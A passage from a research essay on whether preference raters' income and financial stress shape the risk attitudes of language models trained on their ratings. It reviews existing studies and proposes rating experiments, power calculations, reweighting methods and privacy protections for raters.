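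Rankings also hide the size of the differences. How well a model matched people in general depended mainly on the model and much less on the group. Berber and Oğuztüzün report in *Who Benefits from Alignment?* that earlier research on language models found the opposite lean, towards people with more education and higher incomes. So there is no consistent sign that models share the opinions of poorer people, let alone their attitudes to risk.

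### Experiments with simulated people

Berber and Oğuztüzün did include income in a training experiment, but they used simulated people. They created 5,000 "villagers" whose ages, incomes and education followed American census figures. Each villager had preferences among responses to ten everyday problems, some about money or work and some about relationships. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on all 50,000 choices, then measured how much better the trained model matched each villager's preferences than the original model did.

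Richer and poorer villagers benefited about equally. More educated villagers gained slightly more, mainly on problems with relationships. The experiment did not measure caution, and because everyone's choices went into a single model, it could not show how a model trained only on poor villagers would behave.

A deeper problem with simulated raters is that Llama 3 generated the data, was trained on them and judged the results. If the preferences it generated for poor villagers were not distinctive, the trained model had nothing distinctive to learn. Berber and Oğuztüzün recommend checking the simulated preferences against data from people.

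Language models can also exaggerate differences between people. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had one language model invent 400 people and another classify their attitudes to risk. Llama 3 8B classified 94.5 percent of the women as risk averse but only 24.5 percent of the men, which looks more like a stereotype than an estimate. When the same model chose between gambles while playing each of these people, the differences between men and women almost vanished.

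Liu and colleagues then used such classifications as training data. For a person classified as risk-loving, for example, they used DPO to train the model to prefer a statement about the thrill of betting to one about safe investments. They report that this made the model's choices fit the invented people better, especially in complex tasks. A model can learn to connect a description of a person with an attitude to risk, even when another model guessed that attitude. A developer who replaced poor raters with simulated ones might therefore train a model on a stereotype of how poor people choose.

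### Patience

None of the training experiments above included choices between sooner and later rewards, even though the evidence that money trouble changes people's choices is strongest for time discounting.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's patience by asking it many questions that offer some money now or more money later, and calculating a score from its choices. It also tests whether the model's choices are consistent, and whether the model can solve a similar task that has only one goal. A model that fails these checks may look impatient merely because it is confused. Most of the recent models passed.

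The researchers repeated the patience test with 36 versions of the prompt, and the scores hardly changed. Models' advice seems more sensitive to wording, since Zhang and colleagues changed a third of models' recommendations by stating the same odds as a chance of failure instead of success. Patience about money may therefore be easier to measure reliably than caution in advice.

A consistent score does not show where a model's patience came from. Fish and colleagues tested finished models from several companies, and these models differed in pretraining, rules and raters. A patient model could have learned from patient raters or from the many books and articles that recommend saving.

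## Studies that would test the claim

Four studies could test the claim that raters' finances affect a model's caution. The cheapest is an analysis of existing ratings, and the most expensive requires training hundreds of models.

### Reanalysing existing ratings

A researcher could start with the harm scores that Li and colleagues collected, because all 100 of their raters scored the same 150 requests and answered a question about income. If money affects attitudes to risk, income should matter more for requests that could lead to an uncertain loss, such as one about investing borrowed money, than for requests that are merely rude. Two people who had not seen the scores would first grade each request for how much risk it involves. The researcher would then fit this model:

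score = a + b × income + c × risk + d × (income × risk) + rater effects + request effect + error

The claim is about d, which measures how much income's influence changes as requests become riskier. The statistical model needs two effects for each rater, one for general strictness and one for how strongly they react to risk for reasons other than income. Without the second, the model would treat one person's 150 scores as 150 separate pieces of evidence about income.

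Li and colleagues' analysis of traits left out the rater effects. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), a study of chatbots that make recommendations, shows that one statistical model can include both rater and request effects. Li and colleagues also assumed that the effect of income followed a straight line from low to high, so their analysis would have missed a V-shaped effect.

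*GRASP* (2023), a method for analysing disagreement between groups of raters, checks whether a result could be due to chance by randomly reassigning the raters' profiles and recalculating the result many times. Here the researcher would shuffle the 100 incomes while keeping each person's scores together. If more than 5 percent of the shuffles produced a d at least as far from zero as the real one, chance would be a reasonable explanation.

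A d close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would count against the claim. With only 100 raters, this study could rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Other datasets are less useful for testing the claim. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) includes household income for only six raters; a seventh declined to give it. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has no income data, and its 1,500 participants chose their own topics, so richer and poorer people rarely judged the same answers.

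Researchers can sometimes go back to earlier raters, as *PRISM-X* (2026) did with 530 of the PRISM participants. Asking these raters about their current finances would not reveal their finances when they gave the original ratings in 2023, so they would have to rate new answers too. Raters who return may also differ from those who don't. People aged 18 to 24 made up 20 percent of the original PRISM participants but 15 percent of those who returned.

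### Comparisons that differ only in caution

Ordinary preference data is poorly suited to measuring caution, because a model's answers are often too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, using 15,000 people in five countries and 21 language models. Among other differences, they examined whether answers emphasized personal autonomy or economic and physical security. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, at least one favoured security only about 30 percent of the time. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised this to 53 percent. Standard training methods could not learn people's preferences from the usual sets of answers, because those sets seldom included the relevant choices.

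If both answers to a question about leaving a job for a start-up advise the user to stay, nobody can tell whether the rater would have preferred advice to leave. A new study should therefore pair a cautious answer with a bold one and keep the facts, tone and length as similar as possible.

| Subject | User's question | Cautious answer | Bold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | My energy supplier offers a fixed price of 100 euros a month this winter. On the variable price I'd pay 60 a month if the winter is mild and 130 if it is cold, and both are equally likely. I can afford either. Which should I take? | Take the fixed price. You'll pay 100 euros a month whatever the weather. Avoiding a possible bill of 130 is worth giving up the chance of a cheaper winter. | Take the variable price. You'll pay 95 euros a month on average. The chance of a bill of only 60 is worth the risk of a more expensive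 winter. |
| Law | A client owes me 2,000 euros and offers 1,200 to settle. My lawyer says I have a 70 percent chance of winning the full amount in court. If I lose, I get nothing and pay 300 in costs. I can afford to lose, and the money would arrive on the same date either way. Should I settle? | Accept the settlement. You'll certainly receive 1,200 euros. Avoiding a 30 percent chance of losing in court is worth giving up the possible extra 800. | Go to court. You'll receive 1,310 euros on average. A 70 percent chance of the full 2,000 is worth the risk of losing the case. |

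In both items the bold choice is slightly better on average, so a risk-neutral rater would prefer it. Both users can afford a loss, which makes it harder to justify the cautious answer by the user's need. The legal question also fixes the payment date, so that impatience can't be mistaken for caution. The researcher would adjust the amounts in a pilot until raters split roughly evenly, because a slight change in risk attitude affects more choices when raters are close to undecided.

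A work item could compare a fixed salary with commission, and a health item could compare a treatment that reliably gives a modest benefit with one that either works very well or not at all. Some pairs should differ only in how long the user has to wait, since money trouble affects patience more clearly than it affects risk-taking. Others should differ only in length, to identify raters who pick the longer answer without reading it.

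The researcher would ask raters about their household income, how many months their savings would last, their earnings in each of the last three months, and any recent trouble paying bills. Raters would also choose between gambles and sure amounts for themselves. These questions should come in a separate session after the ratings, because thinking about money trouble can change people's choices.

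If financially strained and secure raters chose the cautious answer about equally often, and strained raters were no more divided among themselves, that would count against the claim. If the two groups chose it at different rates but did not differ in their own gambles, that would suggest that money affects ratings in some other way, such as through beliefs about how often people lose in court.

#### How many raters?

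Suppose secure raters choose the cautious answer 50 percent of the time and strained raters choose it 55 percent of the time. The number of independent ratings needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.55 and 0.50. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. Each group needs about 1,560 ratings.

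Ratings by the same person are not independent, because some people lean towards caution on every question. If each rater judges 30 pairs and the correlation between any two of one person's ratings is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. Each group then needs about 3,830 ratings, or 128 raters. The table shows how this number depends on the assumptions.

| Ratings per person | Raters per group, correlation 0.05 | Raters per group, correlation 0.2 |
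|---|---|---|
| 10 | 226 | 437 |
| 30 | 128 | 354 |
| 100 | 93 | 325 |

The correlation is a guess, which a pilot study would have to replace with an estimate. The calculation also assumes that raters don't influence one another, which may be false if many of them work for the same firm.

It also assumes that the gap is the same for every question. Suppose the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, perhaps because money matters more for legal advice than for health. With 60 questions, the chance of detecting an average gap of 5 points then falls from 80 to about 62 percent. Adding raters would not solve this problem, though more questions would help.

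With 128 raters per group, the margin of error would be about 3.5 points. An observed gap of zero would therefore rule out a true gap of 5 points but not one of 2. Detecting a 2-point gap reliably would take about 800 raters per group.

Power analyses, mostly of comparisons between models rather than between groups of raters, suggest that rating studies are often too small. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that a common design, with three workers and 100 items, often has too little power. Even when ratings vary little, detecting a 5-point difference on a 100-point scale takes at least ten ratings for each of 100 items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that one common measure required at least 25 raters even with 1,000 items.

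The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) kept the number of judgments fixed and varied the number of annotators from 3 to 75. It found that statistical power depended on how many annotators took part and how evenly they shared the work.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to simulate comparisons between a model and a slightly worse one. In one dataset, the same people had rated whole batches of 20 social media comments. When the simulation accounted for this, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

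#### Looking for a V-shape

Comparing two groups would miss a V-shaped relationship if the financially strained group included both unusually cautious and unusually bold people. The researcher should therefore choose a turning point before seeing the ratings, then fit one line below it and another above it. The results support a V only if the two lines slope in opposite directions. Fitting a single curve is less convincing, because the curve can bend back even when the true relationship only levels off.

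Finding enough people below the turning point would be expensive. In the French and British panel, only 3.9 percent of answers were below it, and at that rate a researcher would have to screen about 3,300 people to find 128. Screening with a short questionnaire about unpaid bills and savings would make this affordable, since only the people selected would rate answers.

#### What to adjust for

Strained and secure raters also differ in ways that have little to do with money. Among Li and colleagues' raters, for example, income correlated with age at 0.28. Comparing people of the same age removes confounding by age, but adjusting for some other characteristics can remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

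| Characteristic | Reason to adjust | When adjusting removes part of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older people often earn more and may judge risk differently | Almost never, since money doesn't change a person's age |
| Education | Schooling affects both income and how people read a question | When the study asks about growing up poor, which can cut schooling short |
| Country | Laws, prices and customs differ | When a developer wants the total effect of moving the work abroad |
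| Politics | Political views may affect ideas of harm and go with income | When money trouble has changed those views |
| Platform | Instructions and penalties differ | When need pushes people onto platforms with harsher conditions |

Adjusting for hurry raises the same problem as adjusting for politics or platform. Suppose financially strained raters choose the cautious answer more often only because they rush. A comparison of raters who work equally fast would show no gap, yet higher pay might still change the ratings by letting strained raters slow down. A study would do best to report results with and without such adjustments and explain what each result measures.

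No adjustment of this kind corrects for who chooses to become a rater. Suppose half the public needs money, half likes risk, and the two are unrelated. People who need the money or like uncertain work become raters, and no one else does. Half of the raters who need money will like risk, compared with all of the raters who don't. Need will appear to make raters cautious even though it has no effect on anyone's attitude to risk.

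### Changing the circumstances of the same raters

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by comparing raters with themselves, since each rater's education, country and politics would stay the same. Each person could judge 30 pairs in the week before payday and 30 in the week after, with the order of the weeks and the choice of pairs randomized. If money affected everyone alike, about 50 raters could be enough to detect a 5-point change, rather than the 256 needed to compare groups.

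Rent and other bills often fall due at the same time each month, which could confound the result. To account for this, a developer could pay half the raters two weeks early one month and the other half two weeks early the next. The developer should never delay wages for the experiment.

Developers may already have data for a first check, because their records can show who gave each rating and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes in ratings over time after controlling for the topic, the model version and any new instructions. If ratings don't then change around paydays, there is less reason to expect a brief cash shortage to matter.

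To study the effects of insecure income, which payday timing captures poorly, a developer could randomly offer some raters 20 guaranteed hours a week for three months, paid even when there were too few tasks. The other raters would continue with whatever work appeared. Everyone would judge the same test pairs at the start, after one month and after three, so that raters with more hours would not dominate the results.

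At 15 dollars an hour, guaranteed work for 128 people over 12 weeks would cost about 461,000 dollars. Most of that money would pay for ratings the developer needed anyway. If a quarter of the hours had no tasks, the guarantee would account for about 115,000 dollars of the total.

Guaranteed hours might also raise total income. To help separate the effect of security from that of income, a third group could receive the same extra money in a single payment, with no promise of work. The guarantee might also make raters less afraid of rejection and more willing to express their own views. To check this, the researcher could ask raters both which answer they prefer and which they think the client would prefer.

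Improving raters' finances is easier to justify than worsening them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose experiments that would induce stress, but say these would need ethical review because they could retraumatize people.

The claim would look much weaker if the guarantee clearly reduced money worries but did not change the ratings. If worries stayed the same, the experiment would not have tested the claim. Even after a clear null result, years of insecurity might still shape attitudes in ways that three months of steady work can't undo.

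### Training models on each group's ratings

A developer could test whether differences between raters affect what the model learns by training copies of the same model on ratings from raters in different economic circumstances. The study could follow Ali and colleagues' comparison of rater groups. It should use the same questions for every group and include separate groups below the turning point, just above it and well above it, so that opposite leanings don't cancel out.

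The ideal ratings would come from the guaranteed-hours experiment. Because chance decided which raters received the guarantee, a reliable difference between models trained on the two groups' ratings would have to come from the guarantee or its consequences. Comparing the models would therefore test the full effect of raters' economic circumstances on the risk attitudes models learn.

#### Random splits as a control

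The developer also needs the random-split control described earlier, to show how much models differ when their raters are divided at random. The usual 5 percent standard requires at least 19 random splits, because the real split would then produce the largest of the 20 differences by chance one time in 20. With five training runs for each half, the 20 splits require 200 runs per starting model, or 600 for three starting models.

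*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) shows why such a control is useful. The researchers trained models to predict how 5,002 people would rate the toxicity of online comments, with added parts for groups based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Random groups of the same sizes worked about as well as the real ones, so a model with group information can look successful even when the groups themselves add little. The result does not rule out differences in the groups' average ratings, because the models had already learned from each person's own ratings.

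If the strata come from a survey instead of an experiment, each half of a random split should have the same mix of countries and education levels as the corresponding real group. That would prevent the developer from mistaking an effect of education for an effect of money.

The developer also needs to know whether the experiment could have detected an effect. It could take one half of a random split, change 5 percent of all the choices in that half from bold to cautious, and train another model on the result. If this change made the model more cautious but dividing the raters into strata made no difference, the null result would be much more convincing.

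#### Testing the trained models

The tests should cover the model's own gambles, its advice and its refusals. For gambles, the 13-question test in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* has a game-show item that offers 1,000 dollars in cash, a 50 percent chance of 5,000, a 25 percent chance of 10,000 or a 5 percent chance of 100,000. The average payoffs are 1,000, 2,500, 2,500 and 5,000 dollars, so a model that chose the highest average would get the highest score for risk-taking. Pairs of gambles with equal averages are a better test, and the same study generated some of these.

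To test advice, the models should answer two versions of each new question, one giving the odds as a chance of success and the other as a chance of failure. People who don't know which ratings trained each model would judge how cautious the answers are. These judges should come from all the strata, so that one group's idea of caution does not decide the result.

To test refusals, the developer would use harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, along with some that are really harmful. Without the harmful requests, a model that answered everything would appear to have the right level of caution. The training pairs could leave out refusals, so that a change in the model's refusals would mean caution had spread from advice to a different kind of behaviour.

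If the real strata produced differences no larger than the random splits did on all three tests, but the artificial change had a clear effect, a developer would have little reason to worry about raters' finances for that kind of data and training. A difference only in advice would support a narrower version of the claim.

### Reweighting and the privacy cost

If these studies found a gap, a developer could give some ratings more weight to make the pool resemble a chosen population. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple version in which each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the pool. In their simulation, one group was half the population but supplied only a third of the ratings, so its weight was 1.5 and the other group's was 0.75. Including each of the underrepresented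 group's ratings twice restored the balance.

This made a model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive about as accurate as those from a representative pool, but its yes-or-no classifications hardly changed. Eckman and colleagues found no clear overall improvement for hate speech, which was rarer in the data, though they saw signs of improvement on tweets that raters disagreed about.

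Suppose 60 percent of a developer's ratings come from strained raters, who choose the cautious answer 55 percent of the time, and the rest come from secure raters, who choose it 50 percent of the time. The overall share of cautious choices is 53 percent. If only 20 percent of the target population is strained, reweighting lowers that share to 51 percent. But each rating from a secure rater then counts six times as much as one from a strained rater, so 1,000 independent ratings contain as much information as 600 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also can't supply the views of people who are missing from the pool, or recover opinions that raters withheld because they feared rejection.

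Someone also has to decide whether the target population should be the model's users, the public or the people most affected by its advice. For any of these, the developer must ask raters about their finances to determine each rater's economic stratum.

Collecting information about raters' circumstances could harm them. A company that knew which workers had no savings could offer them less pay, knowing they could not easily refuse. A combination of country, age and income might also identify someone in a small team, even without a name. Kirk and colleagues used pseudonymous identifiers and let participants choose "prefer not to say", but people in serious financial trouble may be especially likely to choose that option, which would leave them out of the analysis.

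A university or another independent body could hold the raters' answers about their finances, link them to the ratings and give the developer only group results. Raters should receive the same pay whether or not they answer. Broad categories, such as less than one month of savings or more than six, would reduce the risk that raters could be identified, but would also make it harder to find any turning point in the relationship between savings and ratings.
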